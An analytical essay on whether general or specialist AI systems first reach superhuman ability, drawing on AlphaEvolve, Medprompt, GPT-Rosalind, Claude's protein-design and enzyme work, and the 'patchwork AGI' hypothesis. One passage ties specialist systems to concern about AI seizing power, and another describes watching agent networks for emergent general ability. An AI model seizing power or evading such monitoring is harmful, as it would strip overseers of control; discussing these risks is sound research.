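The best reason to think general systems will get there first is that most occupations lack specialized training data comparable to the millions of practice games available to game-playing systems. For law, management or research planning, the largest body of relevant material is human writing as a whole, and a network that learns from all of it becomes broad even if its developers didn't intend it to.

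Another reason, which Ngo gave in the AXRP interview, is that end-to-end training adjusts a whole system in response to one feedback signal, so its parts learn to work together. He expected one such system to be much more efficient than many separate systems trying to cooperate. But he was very unsure how much structure developers would still have to build in. For example, the tree search that AlphaGo used to look ahead is very useful, and he thought it would be hard for a network to learn anything like it unaided.

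### Structured systems first, unified systems later

Rohin Shah, whose objection to Drexler also concerned end-to-end learning, accepted in 2019 that something like Drexler's collection of services would arrive before a general agent, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single unified agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone could build it.

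About two years later, Shah stated the idea more precisely. For any task, there is some threshold of data, model size and computing power above which an end-to-end system beats a structured one, at least in situations like those it trained on. Below that threshold, the structured system usually performs better. Harder tasks have higher thresholds. As all three resources grow, unified systems should take over one task after another, while structured systems move on to harder tasks that have only just become feasible. Shah expected this to continue until slightly beyond human-level AI and made no prediction after that.

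Which kind of system becomes superhuman first then depends on when unified systems overtake structured ones. Let *S*(*C*) and *U*(*C*) be the performance of the best structured and unified systems on a task when developers have resources *C*. Suppose both rise with *C*, and *U* overtakes *S* once, at *C**. Let *H* be the performance of the best human.

- If *S*(*C**) > *H*, the structured system passed the best human before it lost its lead, so it was first.
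- If *S*(*C**) < *H*, neither system had passed the best human when the lead changed, so the unified system will be first.

Structured systems are therefore more likely to come first if the standard for "superhuman" is low, and unified systems if it is high. In chess, for example, conventional engines beat world champions years before AlphaZero overtook those engines.

Shah expects structured systems to lead at first and unified systems to overtake them permanently, starting with the easier tasks. This differs from a specialist view like that of Goldfeder and colleagues, in which well-funded specialists keep their lead, and from a simple general-first view, in which specialists never had a lead. Developers have built both kinds of system for programming and mathematics, so those fields are good places to test Shah's forecast.

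But a unified system can still be narrow. Shah himself mentioned Google Translate, in which end-to-end networks replaced software that analysed a sentence's grammar before translating it, and the newer system still only translates. He also conceded that structured systems would cope better with situations unlike those in training. This weakens the case for general systems, because unfamiliar situations are a large part of a chief executive's job.

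### Why many tasks might fall together

Shah also suggested that many abilities could become superhuman at about the same time. He thinks a few underlying abilities, such as the ability to absorb culture, let people learn many tasks quickly, and that almost every task requires these abilities at close to the human level. An AI without them would do badly at nearly everything, but once it had them, it would start to beat people at many tasks within a short period.

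For example, suppose a hundred jobs depend on one shared ability, which people have at a level of 100. Depending on the job, an AI needs a level between 95 and 105 to outperform people. An AI that starts at zero and gains two points a year will outperform people at none of the jobs for more than 45 years, and then at all of them within about five years. If each job required a separate skill, the AI could overtake people in different jobs decades apart. The number of jobs in which the AI outperforms people jumps even though the shared ability improves steadily, so Hanson's evidence that progress comes in small steps doesn't rule out such a jump.

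Human history gives the argument some support. Evolution never selected anyone for skill at theoretical physics or chemistry, so physicists and chemists must be reusing abilities that evolved for other purposes. A reader of the exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky objected that this need not involve a single general mechanism. He pointed out that a toolbox holds tools that are each useful for part of many jobs, and none that builds a wardrobe by itself. But Shah's argument can hold even if the reader is right, because an AI that acquired the last important tool could become able to do many jobs at once.

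It is less clear which abilities are the shared ones. In another comment on Yudkowsky's post, Peter McCluskey cited Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* as reporting that three-year-old children do slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most parts of IQ-like tests and beat them only at social learning. McCluskey took this as support for Hanson, who credits human success to accumulated culture. The finding also fits Shah's choice of example. If learning from others is the crucial ability, language models may already have a good deal of it, since they learn from what people have written.

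In an email that Shah published with his permission, Drexler wrote that direct links between skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek are likely to be sparse because of the tasks themselves. Shah suspected that the limits of human minds were the reason, but said he didn't know how to argue for this. Another reader proposed connecting the inner layers of two networks that do unrelated tasks, training them, and seeing how strong the connections become.

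The example of the hundred jobs also leaves out anything a job needs besides the shared ability. If biology research also requires laboratory experience, AI could succeed at it no earlier than it gains the shared ability, and a lack of experience could delay success by years. Computers already far exceed people in speed and memory, so they surpassed people long ago at tasks that depend mostly on these. Shah's argument therefore applies best to tasks where the shared ability is all that is missing. Statistical analysis of many models' test scores can show how much one common factor accounts for them.

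Reaching the human level may also be easier than passing the best human. A model that learns from human writing has no obvious way to surpass the people who wrote it. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* observed that the leading systems relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly didn't produce new knowledge. Recent results listed by Genewein and colleagues show that this is no longer true, at least in mathematics. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a computer can check many proofs and so provide feedback that doesn't depend on imitation. Business strategy has no such checker, so a general model might match an experienced executive long before it surpassed the best one.

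### What the general view predicts

If the general view is right, the first system to beat the best people at long, data-poor work will also be able to do many other kinds of work. Yudkowsky said something close to this in his debate with Hanson. He thought a specialised machine could beat people at chess, but that it would be hard to match them at biology research without a mind that could also learn many other jobs. He compared the alternative to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. A system that ran research programmes better than the best biologists but could learn no other job would prove him wrong. AlphaFold doesn't, because predicting a protein's structure is a bounded task with many known answers to learn from.

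New general models should also improve in several unrelated fields at once, including at tasks their developers didn't train them for. Shah's argument implies that AI should pass the best humans in many fields, such as chemistry, law and persuasion, at around the same time. On the specialist view, the date for each field depends largely on the money and data available there, so there is little reason for the dates to fall close together.

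If general systems lead, whether an AI can do a task should depend more on the task's length than on its subject. Ngo's forecast implies that a system that can do an hour's work in one field will usually be able to do the same in many others, and will then progress to tasks that take days and weeks. If specialist systems lead instead, AI could be years ahead in one field, completing month-long projects in chemistry while no system could reliably do an hour of legal work.

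## Specialist systems built from general models

In 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, Eric Drexler revisited his 2019 report. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He granted that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that packing many functions into one agent only hides the complexity. He also granted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he concluded that "generality facilitates specialization", since developers were still adapting general models to particular jobs, which made them better, cheaper and more reliable.

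If he is right, the division between general and specialist systems is too simple. The first system to beat the best people in some field could be a specialist that nobody could have built without starting from a general model. How often that happens depends on how much adaptation improves a general model, and on how soon the next general model does as well without it.

### Ways to adapt a general model

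The simplest way to specialize a general model is to continue training it to predict the next word, using text from one field, such as clinical notes or company accounts. The model learns facts and vocabulary that were rare in its original training text. The new training can also overwrite some of what the model learned earlier, so developers often mix in general text.

Bloomberg went further with its financial model, which has about 50 billion weights according to *BloombergGPT* (2023). It trained the model from scratch on both financial and general text, which makes it a borderline case of an adapted specialist. Training on both seems to have kept the model's abilities broad, since *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) ranks it first among models of similar size on general tests, though behind a model ten times larger.

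Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples written by experts. Five clinicians helped prepare the examples for Google's Med-PaLM. Training on such examples makes similar answers more likely, so the model learns which details an expert would include and which caveats matter. But good examples are expensive, and heavy training on one style of answer can make a model worse at others.

In reinforcement learning, an automatic checker can supply the reward, so the model may find methods that no expert would have shown it. DeepMind used this kind of training for AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer can verify, and OpenAI used it for o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model for programming contests. This training works only where developers can build a reliable checker, and the reward doesn't preserve abilities that the checker doesn't test.

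Search adds software around the model without changing its weights. The model keeps its general abilities, but the combined system is narrow and uses far more computation for each answer.

In distillation, developers train a much smaller model on a large model's answers to many examples of one task. The small model is faster and cheaper to run. Drexler cited a 2023 method whose small, task-specific models outperformed much larger general ones. Distillation usually sacrifices the most breadth, because a small network has little capacity for other tasks. It is also unlikely to produce the first superhuman ability at a task, since the large model must already do that task fairly well.

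### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve is the clearest example of search around a general model. A user gives it a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores solutions. It then repeats four steps:

1. It selects some of the better-scoring programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. Google's Gemini models propose changes to those programs. The faster model, Flash, supplies many ideas, and the stronger model, Pro, supplies fewer but better ones.
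3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores the result.
4. The system stores the programs and their scores, and the best ones feed the next round.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain why it helps to search through programs that describe mathematical objects instead of searching through the objects directly. Suppose a mathematician wants to connect 50 points with as many links as possible without forming a closed loop of three or four links. An ordinary search adds or removes one link at a time and often gets stuck on a mediocre network that no single change improves. The best network is highly regular, so a short program can describe it, while many of the mediocre networks may have no short description. A search through programs is therefore more likely to avoid those mediocre networks.

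For most problems, the researchers had AlphaEvolve write programs that themselves search for a solution. Each program gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow request to a language model can then start a search that takes little compute and covers millions of candidates. Early programs tend to explore widely, and later ones make fine adjustments.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a specialist system of the same name, adapted from general models. The paper reports that, on more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. DeepMind had earlier built AlphaTensor specifically to find such methods, but for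 4×4 matrices it had improved on Strassen's only in binary arithmetic.

AlphaEvolve has produced practical gains too. A scheduling rule it found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it sped up an important operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened training by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system also improved a specialist model for correcting DNA sequencing errors, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It helped another specialist network find workable solutions to a power-grid problem in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. These are the company's own figures, but they show that an adapted specialist can also improve specialists that others trained from scratch.

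AlphaEvolve's mathematical results meet the standard of doing something no person has done. They are weaker evidence that it is better than the best mathematicians, because Georgiev and colleagues think experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. Its main advantage was being able to work on many problems at once with little supervision. It did best on problems where small improvements steadily raised the score, and sometimes struggled on others.

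AlphaEvolve's performance also depends on the general model inside it. Its 2023 predecessor, FunSearch, used small language models, took millions of samples and did not benefit from larger models, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and does benefit from stronger models. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many requests as an expensive one, but still beat the published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions. Georgiev and colleagues also found that a mixture of models sometimes beat the strongest ones alone, perhaps because weaker models add variety.

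The search software itself is fairly easy to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

Some evaluators are much harder to get right than others. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a mathematical problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In such cases, much of the specialist knowledge comes from the people who write the evaluator.

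### Medicine and finance in 2023

Early studies tested whether adaptation helps by comparing specialist models with GPT-4. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medicine. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%. GPT-4, given five fixed examples in its prompt, scored 81.4%.

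The researchers then tried a method they called Medprompt. For each question, it found the five most similar questions in a training set and showed them to GPT-4 with explanations GPT-4 had written. Medprompt had discarded any explanation that led to a wrong answer. GPT-4 then answered the question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and Medprompt took the most common answer.

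Medprompt raised GPT-4's score to 90.2%. With simple prompting, GPT-4 had trailed Med-PaLM 2 on seven of nine medical question sets, but with Medprompt it led on eight and tied on the other. In a simpler version of the test, GPT-4 also scored higher when the examples it was given used its own explanations (86.9%) than when they used explanations written by clinical experts (83.8%).

The comparison between Medprompt and Med-PaLM 2 is weaker evidence against specialisation than it looks. Medprompt took its examples from medical training questions, so GPT-4 was partly adapted to medicine, though its weights did not change. Med-PaLM 2 started from a different general model, so the comparison cannot separate the value of fine-tuning from the strength of the underlying model. Nori and colleagues also caution that multiple-choice exams do not capture the complexity of medical practice.

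In finance, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT and with much smaller models trained for a single task.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment in news and posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
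| Answering linked questions about financial reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat the large financial model on three of the four tasks, perhaps because it was larger, as Li and colleagues suggest. The small models did best at classifying headlines and finding names, where the set of possible labels is fixed. But their skill could be very narrow. A name-finder of the same kind scored only 17.2 when trained on general text instead of similar agreements.

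Financial professionals outscored every system in the comparison at answering questions about reports. They scored 89.4 on the linked questions and 91.2 on a set of single questions, where GPT-4's best result was 78.0.

Nori and colleagues also tried Medprompt on exam questions in law, accounting, nursing and other subjects. It raised GPT-4's scores by an average of 7.3 points over a plain request, about the same gain as in medicine. This shows that the prompting method also works outside medicine. But they did not compare GPT-4 with a model trained on legal text, so the study doesn't show whether legal training would have helped more.

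### GPT-Rosalind and its parent model

A cleaner test compares the same model before and after adaptation. OpenAI made this possible in 2026 with GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for biology and drug research. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the June version as OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 with further training on life-science data. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* and *Introducing LifeSciBench* (both 2026).

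| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneBench | Long analyses of genetic data | 20.4% | 21.6% |
| MedChemBench | Drug chemistry | 25.1% | 27.5% |
| LabWorkBench | Improving and troubleshooting laboratory experiments | 55.8% | 63.2% |
| LifeSciBench | Research tasks written by scientists | 25.7% | 36.1% |

GPT-Rosalind led by one to ten points. It also used 31% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on GeneBench, so adaptation improved efficiency more than accuracy there.

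The largest lead came on LifeSciBench, which has 750 tasks, each with a detailed marking scheme. An answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. On text-only tasks, GPT-Rosalind raised the pass rate from 29.9% to 45.1%. On tasks with files or web links, the rate rose only from 21.9% to 28.1%, and GPT-Rosalind did little better than GPT-5.5 at designing genetic constructs. The extra training may have taught the model more about what scientists want in a written answer than about exact technical work.

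There are other reasons to treat these leads cautiously. OpenAI designed all four tests and uses LifeSciBench to guide GPT-Rosalind's development. The comparison covers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI but leaves out Anthropic's Claude models, as R&D World noted. OpenAI also trained GPT-Rosalind to answer advanced biology questions that GPT-5.5 may refuse, so refusals, rather than a difference in ability, could explain part of the gap.

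The earlier version came closer to a superhuman result. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a test on unpublished RNA sequences that compared the model with 57 past scores from human experts. The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of experts at predicting what the sequences do, and around the 84th at designing new ones. These results are very good but fall short of the best individual expert, and taking the best of ten attempts overstates the model's typical performance.

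Purpose-built programs also remain hard to beat at some of this work. OpenAI compared the June version of GPT-Rosalind with Ledidi, a free and fairly simple program for designing DNA sequences. OpenAI had chosen an 80% win rate as a sign of significant ability, and GPT-Rosalind fell well below that.

GPT-Rosalind seems to have lost little general ability through adaptation. OpenAI describes it as comparable to GPT-5.5 outside biology and no better at hacking, though it published no detailed results for general abilities. The adapted model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all of OpenAI's biological and chemical risk tests except one on virology.

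If a specialist built from a general model became superhuman at biology, it would still have most of the general model's skill at programming, persuasion and planning. This matters for the concern about AI seizing power, because the first superhuman system in a field could be a specialist and still combine several dangerous abilities.

### How long the lead lasts

The length of a specialist's lead depends on how much adaptation adds, how long it takes and how fast general models improve. Suppose adaptation adds *b* points on some test and takes *d* months after the release of the general model. If general models gain *g* points a month, they will match the specialist *b*/*g* months after that release. The specialist therefore leads for

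*b*/*g* − *d* months,

and if this number is negative, it is behind before it comes out. Take an adaptation that adds three points and takes one month. If general models gain one point a month, the specialist leads for two months. If they gain two points a month, it leads for only two weeks.

BloombergGPT had almost no time in front. Bloomberg presented it in March 2023, the same month that OpenAI released GPT-4.

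GPT-Rosalind's lead on LifeSciBench also appears to have been short. OpenAI published the system card for the June version on 3 June. About five weeks later, on 9 July, it released a new family of general models, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The strongest of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 59.9% on AnotherWrapper's *Lifescibench* leaderboard, and the later GPT-6 Astra scores 60.3%.

It is unclear which of the benchmark's two measures the leaderboard uses. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) reports that GPT-Rosalind scores 57.6% when partial answers earn credit and has a pass rate of 36.1%. The general models are ahead whichever measure the leaderboard uses, narrowly if it is the first and by a wide margin if it is the second. But these figures are second-hand, and the test settings may have differed.

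A general model may be able to catch up with a specialist one by using more computation, without needing a new version. GPT-5.5 Pro uses roughly ten times as much computation per answer as GPT-Rosalind, and OpenAI expected it to do better in some areas. The leaderboard LLM Stats lists a self-reported GeneBench score of 33.2% for GPT-5.5 Pro, compared with 21.6% for GPT-Rosalind, though the test conditions may have differed. Adapting a model may therefore achieve an ability with less computation per answer, without extending what the laboratory's best system can do.

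OpenAI's marketing now puts efficiency first. The product page, *Rosalind*, lists GPT-Rosalind's improvements in performance per token as 53.7% on GeneBench, 18.0% on MedChemBench and 19.6% on LabWorkBench, without naming the model used for comparison. The June scores and token counts for GPT-5.5 give almost exactly the same percentages, so the comparison is probably still with GPT-5.5 rather than the newer general models. On LifeSciBench, performance per token improved by only 4.42% even though the pass rate rose by about 40%, probably because GPT-Rosalind used many more tokens on that test.

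A company can regain the lead by adapting each new general model. This takes much less time when the adaptation is software around the model than when the company has to retrain the weights. AlphaEvolve's developers, for example, can replace the Gemini model inside it and keep the same evaluators. Such software doesn't necessarily become less useful with a newer model. Microsoft's diagnostic system helped GPT-5.5 more than GPT-5.

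Domain training is easier for general models to absorb. A laboratory can add the data from its specialist to the training of its next general model, which can then gain the same ability. Adapted specialists could still set many of the records, even if they led general models by only five weeks each time. Their leads should last longer where a company has data that the developers of general models cannot obtain, or an evaluator that took months to build.

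## General agents that use specialist tools

A developer can also leave a general model's weights unchanged and let it call specialist programs. In 2023 GPT-4 could not reliably multiply 12,345 by 98,765, but it could recognise a multiplication problem and pass the numbers to a calculator. With the calculator, it could do arithmetic faster and more accurately than any human. A general model can reach superhuman protein-structure prediction in the same way. It has to call a predictor when one would help, give it the right input and interpret the output, but it doesn't have to predict structures well itself.

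ChemCrow was one of the first general agents to use specialist tools in science. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a list of 18 tools, mostly for chemistry, with a description of each. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning, names a tool and supplies the input. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. GPT-4 reasons about the result and either calls another tool or answers.

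### A protein-design campaign, step by step

The strongest result so far probably comes from Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, designed minibinders, which are small proteins that latch onto a target protein. Many medicines work by binding to a target in this way. The campaign went as follows:

1. **Reading.** Claude had internet access, a collection of papers on protein design and a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, or some 20,000 words.
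2. **Choosing a site.** Anthropic's staff picked the target proteins, and Claude chose where on each one to attach a binder.
3. **Designing.** Claude ran publicly available specialist models, some of which propose a shape for the binder while others propose a chain of amino acids that should fold into that shape.
4. **Predicting.** Other specialist models predicted the structure of the binder and target together, and Claude put the designs through several rounds of improvement.
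5. **Filtering.** Claude kept designs that were new, varied, and likely to bind, stay dissolved and be easy for cells to produce.
6. **Testing.** Staff ordered 30 designs for each target from each run, and two outside companies made and tested them.

All the revision happened on a computer. The sessions lasted a day or two and laboratory tests take weeks, so Claude could not use the test results to improve its designs.

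For 14 of the 15 targets that gave clear results, at least one of Claude's designs bound. The hit rate, the share of designs that bind, is more informative than this count because most targets received around 90 designs. If every design had an independent 10% chance of binding, a batch of 30 would contain at least one binder with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The real chance is lower because some targets are much harder than others.

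| Model | Set-up | Limit on computing | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | All targets in one 48-hour session | 12,500 chip-hours in total | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview | All targets in one 48-hour session | 12,500 chip-hours in total | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview | Separate 24-hour sessions for each target | 2,500 chip-hours per target | 35.1% |

Anthropic gives 10 to 15% as typical, based on a public database of earlier designs. Those designs come from many campaigns with different targets and budgets, so the comparison is rough.

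The protein RBX1 allows a better comparison, because Adaptyv Bio, one of the testing companies, had already run a public design competition for it. Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 40%, compared with 3.7% for the human entrants, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winner from a field of 245. But the entrants may have had far less computing power, and a competition doesn't necessarily attract the best experts.

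### Tool, agent and human steering

These results mix the skill of the tools, the agent's judgement in using them, and whatever guidance people gave. Comparisons can help to separate them. Let *P*(*u*, *t*) be the performance of user *u* with tools *t*. Then

*P*(agent, tools) − *P*(agent, no tools)

measures what the tools add for that agent, while

*P*(agent, tools) − *P*(expert, same tools)

measures whether the agent uses them better than an expert would. To measure steering, researchers could give the same agent a short prompt and then a long one written by specialists. These differences won't add up to neat shares of the credit, because a design model without a user produces nothing.

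The 2023 studies mostly compared models with and without tools. Expert chemists graded ChemCrow and plain GPT-4 on correctness, reasoning and completeness. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) puts ChemCrow's lead at 4.4 points out of 10. GPT-4 scored higher only on easier tasks, such as making paracetamol, where it could rely on memory. ChemCrow also planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and three known catalysts, then made them on an IBM robotic platform.

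Coscientist was a similar agent that could search the web, run code, read equipment manuals and operate laboratory hardware. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, asked it and several language models without tools how to make seven common compounds. With web search, GPT-4 got top marks in every trial for four of them and was the only system to give an acceptable answer for ibuprofen. It did worse than some models without tools on two others, perhaps because those compounds are so widely described. Even a simple tool is more useful to a better agent. GPT-3.5 with the same search tool did worse overall than GPT-4, mainly because it failed to follow formatting instructions.

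Neither system was superhuman, since a trained chemist could have made all these compounds. The studies also did not test chemists who had the same tools.

The Virtual Lab gave the agents more control over the research plan. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the system to redesign nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to bind newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. A human researcher set the problem. An AI "principal investigator" then decided what expertise the project needed and created the other agents, according to Stanford University (2025). These included an immunologist and a computational biologist, and a critic checked their work.

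*Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* explains how the agents built a pipeline from three existing programs. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, scored mutations to four known nanobodies. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how the mutants would fit against the virus, and Rosetta, a molecular modelling program, refined the predictions. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built 'scientists' get the job* reports that two of the 92 resulting designs showed particular promise against new strains in laboratory tests. John Pak, whose laboratory tested the designs, called the pipeline "quite creative" but also "very reasonable". The agents chose a sensible combination of tools in a few days, but a good human team might have chosen the same one.

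Stanford's Biomni covers a much wider range of biomedical work. It finds suitable tools and databases for a question, writes code to run them and revises its plan as results arrive. Researchers tested it on more than 400 tasks, and it matched senior scientists at diagnosing rare diseases, identifying disease-causing genes and finding new uses for existing drugs, according to the medical information service epocrates. Biomni also wrote a protocol for a gene-cloning experiment that worked at the first attempt, though that was a single demonstration. Its advantage over experts was speed, as it took minutes to do analyses that take people hours. Jure Leskovec, one of its developers, thinks biomedical science lacks speed. In Labcompare's *University Trains AI Co-Scientist on bioRxiv Data*, he argues that the hurdle is "not intelligence or ideas; it is mechanics".

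Human steering is the hardest part to measure, because a person can do most of it before the agent starts. Anthropic's staff gave Claude no scientific guidance during the protein campaign, but the long prompt contained a great deal of it. Without a run on a short prompt, nobody can tell how much of the result came from the expertise in the long one. Anthropic expects that active guidance from protein designers would improve the results further.

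### The enzyme claim

In September 2026, a public dispute arose over how much scientists had steered Claude. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed and reported a repeating DNA pattern beside one of the genes in viruses that infect bacteria. Human scientists did all the laboratory work.

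Biologists already knew of the enzyme itself. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the claimed novelty is the repeating pattern and an additional protein. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, objected that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre told CNN that he had put dissertation drafts and analyses into his private Claude account. He said he could not show that Anthropic had deliberately taken the work.

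*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, gives Mestre's two explanations. Information about his research might have reached the model through training, or, as he thought more plausible, the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's account suggests. In either case, people would deserve more of the credit. A third possibility is that Claude found the pattern independently. Mestre may still have been first, but Claude would still have shown real judgement. The full prompts and training records would help decide between these explanations.

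Outside experts disagreed about how much the agents contributed. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought it "a real shift" for a model to take a broad direction and then judge what was interesting. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists, and said agents are very good at grunt work when experts direct them. The search was superhuman in speed, since Anthropic estimates that an expert would need weeks or months for it. There is much less evidence that the agents chose better leads than an expert would have with the same data and enough time.

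### Where these systems fail

Bran and colleagues warn that a tool is useless if the agent gives it bad input, and bad output can mislead the agent in turn. They also found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad ones. When asked to grade answers, it preferred those from GPT-4 without tools because they were fluent and looked complete, but human chemists found factual errors in them.

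Coscientist made a simpler mistake when it used the wrong name for a command that controls a heating and shaking device. It then looked up the manual and corrected its program. In another test, it had to work out which wells on a plate held red, yellow and blue liquid. It had the right measurements but needed a hint to think about how colours absorb light.

Newer agents still misread results. In a separate test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 analysed a chemical sample and reported that four peaks in a measurement had disappeared, but its own check then showed that only two had. Claude wrote its own code to analyse the raw files, without the manufacturer's software, and calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. An agent that can program may therefore need specialist software less often for routine work.

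In protein design, how the agent used the tools seems to have limited the results on most targets. Mythos Preview did better when it worked on one target at a time, though it also had nearly three times as much computing power per target, and the two sets of targets differed slightly. On TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, Opus 4.8 succeeded and the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed, though both had the same tools. Anthropic doesn't know why, and on such a hard target the difference could be partly luck.

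None of the 90 binders designed for maltose-binding protein was a confirmed success. The tools may have been the limit, since the protein's smooth surface gives a binder little to attach to. But no expert used the same tools on the same budget for comparison, so it is hard to rule out that the agent used them poorly here too.

Laboratory work sets a different limit, because better judgement can't remove the weeks it takes to test a design. Chemistry has similar constraints. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of catalyst research, reports that most studies using language models are demonstrations with constrained tasks, carefully chosen tools and substantial human oversight.

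### The patchwork hypothesis

Some researchers expect combinations of systems to produce general ability as well as superhuman results in one field. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills. For example, a coordinator could assign one agent to search for news, another to extract figures from company filings and a third to analyse trends, then write the summary for a financial report.

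Tomašev and colleagues mainly argue that a frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses will use cheaper specialised agents wherever those are good enough. Shared communication standards make it easier for these agents to find and hire one another. The group's general ability could then grow gradually, or jump when someone introduces a better coordinator. Developers might not notice, because they usually test agents one at a time. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general.

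The economic argument applies better to routine work than to the first superhuman results, where developers are willing to spend heavily. A more serious objection is that the members of the network may not be narrow. Tomašev and colleagues themselves note that the agents may be copies of one base model, which would make coordination easier. The 950 agents in the enzyme search were all Claude. Such a network gets its breadth from one set of weights, however many agents it has. Even the financial report needs no network if a single agent can search, read filings and run code.

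Single agents have also improved since the paper cited a limit of under three hours for most models on software tasks. METR, which measures this limit by how long the tasks take skilled people, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in 2026. People may also fill some of the network's gaps. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the result a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs. In the Virtual Lab and the enzyme search, however, people set the objectives.

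Drexler similarly claimed in his 2019 report that broadly capable systems coordinate narrower ones. He argued that superhuman competence, in people and machines alike, comes from organisations whose parts have different knowledge and skills. The protein campaign fits this description well, since separate models proposed shapes, chose sequences and predicted structures. Ngo raised the strongest objection, that the coordinator would itself have to be a general agent. The evidence so far favours Ngo. All the agents described here run on general language models, and GPT-4 used a search tool better than GPT-3.5 did. Drexler was right about the division of labour, but the general model has become more important to it than he expected.

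### Which forecast gets the credit

A fair test compares the agent with human experts who have the same tools. If a chess assistant beats a grandmaster by calling Stockfish, the result supports the specialist forecast, because the grandmaster could do just as well with Stockfish. If an agent beats the best experts who use the same tools with similar resources, the agent's own judgement explains the win, and the result supports the general forecast.

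By that test, the 2023 chemistry agents count for neither side, because they weren't superhuman. The RBX1 result counts provisionally for the general forecast, since the entrants could also use public design models and no specialist program ran the whole campaign. An expert team with the same computing budget could still overturn that. The enzyme claim should count for neither side until it is clear how much humans directed the work. Specialist programs still get credit for the skills they supplied, such as structure prediction, and none of these results shows that a general model could have done the work alone.

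## Which systems first met the milestones in expert surveys

Anyone who picks milestones after systems have met them can choose ones that favour their own view. Lists written in advance avoid this problem. The most useful one comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016.

### The 2016 list

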